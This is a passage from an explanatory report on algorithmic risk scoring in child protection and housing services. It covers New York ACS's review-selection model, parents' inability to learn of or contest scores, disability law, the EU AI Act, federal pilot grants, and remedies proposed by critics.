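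Differences in eligibility probably explain part of this, since more White clients had been homeless for a long time or had a disability. The group was small, with 399 assessments, and after the researchers adjusted for such differences, the remaining racial gap could have been due to chance. The pandemic also changed the county's housing services during the study. Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-wrote the study, but its result is not favorable to the tool.

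In child protection, too, equal scores may not lead to equal decisions. The county changed how it ranked people, but its eligibility criteria and its rules for people with few records still affected who received help. Unlike call screeners, staff had little freedom to move anyone up or down the list, and places went to people with high scores much more consistently than before.

Errors in housing scores and child protection scores also tend to harm different people. A jail record can raise a homeless man's priority for a flat, but in child protection screening it can contribute to a decision to investigate his children's home. A wrong housing score usually harms people by rating them too low, whereas critics of child protection scores worry most about families rated too high.

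The researchers measured who received a place, not whether the places went to the people who gained most from them. They also left out families and young people, whose places depend on further criteria, so the study provides no direct evidence about parents with children. Hello Baby is the closest equivalent in child protection, because a high score there also brings an offer that people can refuse. But unlike the homeless adults, most mothers whom Hello Baby's model selects have not already asked the county for help.

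## Can families find out about a score and challenge it?

Families usually can't find out about a score or challenge it. New York City's child protection agency does not tell parents, their lawyers or even its own caseworkers when a model has flagged a family's case for extra review. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers in Allegheny County weren't allowed to know the score either. American parents have a right to hear the allegations against them and to appeal a formal finding, but those rights don't clearly extend to a score.

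### How New York picks cases for a second look

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) carries out about 50,000 investigations a year and has the quality assurance staff to review about 3,000 of them while they are open. Since May 2018 a model has helped choose which ones. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual list required by city law, the model runs on the tenth day of an investigation. It estimates each child's chance of appearing in a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse over the next 24 months. A family's rank is based on the highest estimate among its children.

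Every family on the list is already under investigation, so the score matters through how much more closely ACS examines the ones it picks. The city says reviewers check for missing paperwork or skipped steps and ask the field office to correct them. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes a more extensive review, in which a senior specialist may call investigators to an "action meeting" and tell them to interview relatives, contact other people who know the family, refer the parents to services or consult the agency's family court lawyers. Any of these steps could protect a child whose situation a rushed investigator had misjudged, but they also involve asking more people more questions about the family, and may bring a court case closer.

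The Markup obtained an internal ACS audit of the model through a records request. The audited version used 279 variables, including the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes, the mother's age, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the neighbourhood. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists whether a parent was abused as a child. Race is not one of the variables, but ACS conceded that geography may partly stand in for it.

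Some published criticism of the model is out of date. The Markup reported that ACS had trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child, and Defector repeated this in August 2026. By then ACS had retrained the model on about 815,000 records from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. The previous year's list, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (2025), recorded no update for 2024, so the retraining probably dates from 2025. The objection that the records reflect whom people report still stands. The outcome the model predicts is arguably a weak point too, because ACS's own investigators decide what counts as substantiated, whereas in Allegheny a judge has to approve a removal.

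According to Defector, ACS argues that the models need no public oversight because they only set priorities for staff. But ACS has not studied whether its reviews lead to more removals or to safer children. A spokesperson told The Markup that designing an experiment to find out was not feasible. The unit can review only so many cases, however, so researchers could compare families just inside and just outside that limit, as they did at Allegheny's cut-off. The comparison would be cleaner in New York, because neither the reviewers nor the investigators there see the scores.

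ACS compared the model with the criteria it had used before, such as whether the child was under one, and found that the model was better at identifying past cases of harm. ACS also acknowledged that, because severe harm is so rare, the model's predictions are "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

### What parents know

Ashleigh Washington, whose essay on New York appeared in Just Tech, interviewed thirteen Black parents whom ACS had investigated. Two had heard of the agency's algorithms, and none knew that information about their own family fed a score. The sample is small, but a larger one would probably give similar results because ACS does not tell families about flags.

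The city describes the model in a public document every year, so EFF (2025), a digital rights group, goes too far in writing that the algorithm "operates in complete secrecy". But a mother who read the entry could not learn from it whether ACS had flagged her case.

Parents may also supply the data without realising it. Several in Washington's study signed forms releasing medical records, some under pressure and without understanding what the forms covered. One signed because she "just wanted them out of my face". Caseworkers fill in a family assessment that includes questions about mental health and coping. At least seventy items from it go into a second ACS model, which predicts repeat maltreatment. Parents who knew this might answer more carefully or stop answering.

 

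### Notice, explanation, correction and a lawyer

States that take money under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, the main federal statute, must have agency staff tell people the allegations against them at first contact. They must also let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, and promptly remove unsubstantiated reports from any records that the public or employers can see. But the law lets agencies keep those reports in their own files to help with future risk assessments, even though they might be the records a parent most wants left out of a model.

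None of this gives a parent notice of a score. Notice would be easy to give in New York, because an investigator has normally visited by the tenth day and telling the family about a flag then would not warn anyone who had something to hide. A warning before the first visit would be riskier, since a violent parent could use the time. A state bill called the Digital Fairness Act would require agencies that use an automated tool on people to inform them and let them contest the decision. Legal Services NYC (2025) describes a more basic proposal that would require caseworkers to tell parents their rights at the start of an investigation.

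Knowing only the score would not help a parent much. In one Allegheny case, a screener attributed a high score to the record of a jailed father. The mother could have explained that he had no contact with the child, but only if someone had told her that his record was the reason. Allegheny's model adds up weighted items, so the county could list the few that raised a family's score most. For a more complicated model, such a list would be harder to produce and would reflect less accurately how the model works.

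Katie Valdez's case suggests that correction is even harder. Valdez, a mother in Manhattan, told her children's father to leave in 2022 and got an order of protection against him. For more than a year afterwards, she says, ACS caseworkers repeatedly came to her home, sometimes in the middle of the night, and searched her children's bodies for signs of abuse. *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) reports that the father pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. ACS says that state law requires it to look into every report, even ones that may be fake, and that it refers suspected malicious callers to prosecutors.

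Her lawsuit is about the visits, and nothing suggests a model flagged her. But the New York model has counted calls, so an angry former partner could raise a mother's score by calling. Deleting such calls would require someone to decide they were false, which in this case took a criminal conviction. The record would also be accurate in a narrow sense, because the calls did happen.

Defence lawyers can't currently find out about scores on parents' behalf. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing in the material ACS hands over before a hearing suggests that it used these tools. Even full access would come late, because parents with a court-appointed lawyer typically first meet that lawyer in court, after the investigation has ended and the agency has brought charges, according to The Appeal. By then, a review prompted on day ten would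 already have had its effect. The many parents who never go to court would not see any of the material.

One reason to keep scores out of court is that a judge who learns that a model ranked a family among the most dangerous in the city may give the ranking too much weight. Letting only the parents' side see the score and decide whether to raise it would make this less likely.

### Disability law

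In early 2023 the Associated Press reported that Justice Department lawyers were looking into whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* reports that the county responded that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities and that staff make the final decisions. The first point doesn't address disability. No public finding, settlement or lawsuit seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still open.

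In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by bodies that take federal money. The rule forbids child welfare decisions that rest on "speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations" that a parent with a disability cannot safely care for a child. In the ACLU's audit, a record of public mental health or addiction treatment added up to three points to a score when everything else was equal. That weight is a generalisation, because it is drawn from what happened to other parents with such records. The county could reply that the score only prompts a visit, during which staff learn about the particular parent. No court seems to have decided whether the rule forbids this use of treatment records.

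Texas and other states sued in September 2024 to block the rule, but its child welfare provisions appear to still be in force. HHS, which is largely responsible for enforcing them, is now also paying states to build predictive models.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover child protection?

The Act does not name child protection scoring among its "high-risk" uses, but two items on the list come close. One covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public assistance and services, which would probably include some models that decide whom to offer help. The other covers systems that police forces use to assess who may become a victim of crime, but a social work agency is not normally a police force. A model that ranks reports for investigation therefore has no obvious place on the list, though a lawyer could argue that it belongs there. As a result, the Act may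 protect families more clearly when a model helps decide whether to offer them a service than when it helps decide whether to investigate them.

An agency that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell them so, and those seriously affected can ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no family can rely on them yet.

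### Washington pays for models that some states have dropped

American federal policy has moved towards more scoring. An executive order of November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, directs HHS's Administration for Children and Families (ACF) to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics. In its March 2026 issue brief, ACF argued that most agencies still depend on manual checklists with "minimal predictive accuracy", and that models are more accurate, more consistent and quicker to use. It also cited randomised trials as showing the "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities. The cautious wording is justified, because the Colorado trial's gains were small and, on disparities, uncertain.

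In May 2026 ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots. It plans to make about ten three-year awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, or at most $200,000 a year per agency (*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, 2026). Only state, territorial and tribal agencies can apply, so the counties that produced most of the evidence cannot apply directly. The uses ACF most wants to see include hotline scoring and flagging high-risk investigations.

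Grant holders must involve families and communities in design and oversight, recheck the model's weights and thresholds, and consider when staff may override the model. The project requirements do not include telling a family that the agency has scored it or giving the family a way to object. ACF also bars spending the money on diversity and equity activities, including research, as far as the law allows. An agency could reasonably wonder whether measuring the racial gap in its scores would break that condition, even though ACF wants applicants to have experience in reducing bias.

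Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana will use its $600,000 to match foster children with foster families, not to score parents. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, told Route Fifty that predictive tools can be useful but won't fix every cause of poor decisions, especially while agencies are short of staff.

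In May 2022, a few weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of the Allegheny tool, Oregon told its hotline staff that they would stop using a score inspired by that tool at the end of June. Officials said they wanted to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Screeners moved to Structured Decision Making, the checklist system, which also assesses risk. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Oregon's screening before and after the change. Such a comparison would be useful, because removing a score can test its effects as well as introducing one can.

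California, Illinois and Los Angeles have all dropped risk-scoring tools, but none did so because of a parent's individual challenge. California dropped its hotline model after a three-year pilot that began in 2016. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could add racial bias, according to The Markup. A similar model had outperformed the checklist on past California cases, but that does not guarantee that staff who see the score will make better decisions. Illinois and Los Angeles had earlier abandoned tools that raised far too many false alarms.

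### Which part of the argument each remedy would break

Critics argue that lopsided files give poor families higher scores, that higher scores lead to more visits, and that the visits cause harm and add new entries to the files. Most of the proposed remedies interrupt only one of these steps.

Disclosure cannot undo a visit that a score has already prompted, but a mother who learns which records raised her score can dispute the wrong ones before anyone calls the hotline again. This helps only if the agency corrects its files, and it does not help with old entries that are accurate.

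Dropping contested data makes the scores depend less on the files. The ACLU's audit suggests that this would reduce accuracy only slightly and change little overall, though it could matter a great deal to a parent whose treatment record alone pushes the family over the high-risk threshold.

Outside audits do not by themselves stop a risk score from leading to more intrusion, but they can show at which steps it does. ACS's internal audit covered accuracy and race, and The Markup had to request it. Jennifer Gutiérrez, a New York City council member, has proposed external teams to oversee the city's automated tools. Such a team would be most useful if it followed what happened to flagged families, because rerunning the model on old files cannot show whether a review helped anyone.

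Using scores only to offer help would do more than any other change to the tools to separate scores from investigations. ACS already uses one model this way on a small scale. It ranks families in preventive services by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter, and staff use the ranking as one way to find candidates for 100 housing vouchers. A family wrongly ranked high may get an offer it didn't need in place of another family. If all scores were limited to offers of help, hotline screeners would still have to decide about every report, but without the kind of score that may have reduced harm in Colorado. Workers who deliver the help would also still have to report what worried them.

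In its announcement, ACF argues for using scores to screen families out, which would directly reduce the number of visits. However, its list of preferred projects includes flagging high-risk cases but nothing specifically for closing low-risk ones. ACS has a model that finds low-risk families who have spent a long time in preventive services. It uses the results only for internal planning, though the same list could help staff decide which families can leave those services.

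Screening out low-scoring reports can widen the racial gap in investigations even as it reduces investigations for both groups. Suppose an agency investigates 500 of every 1,000 reports about Black families and 400 of every 1,000 about White families, then starts closing the reports with the lowest scores. Black families tend to have longer files and higher scores, so this spares 50 of them and 100 White families. The agency now investigates 450 and 300, and the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 15. Whether critics should welcome that depends on whether they care more about the total or the gap. Some families would also have low scores only because the agency knew little about them, as staff in Los Angeles found.

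Abolition can mean ending the score or ending investigations. Without the score, screeners would still read the files, and Allegheny's screeners investigated Black families more often before they had a score. Ending investigations, which Roberts proposes as part of abolishing the whole system, would end the visits and everything that follows from them. It would also remove whatever made children near Allegheny's cut-off less likely to be injured while an investigation was open, so abolitionists need to show that money, housing or some other help would protect those children as well.
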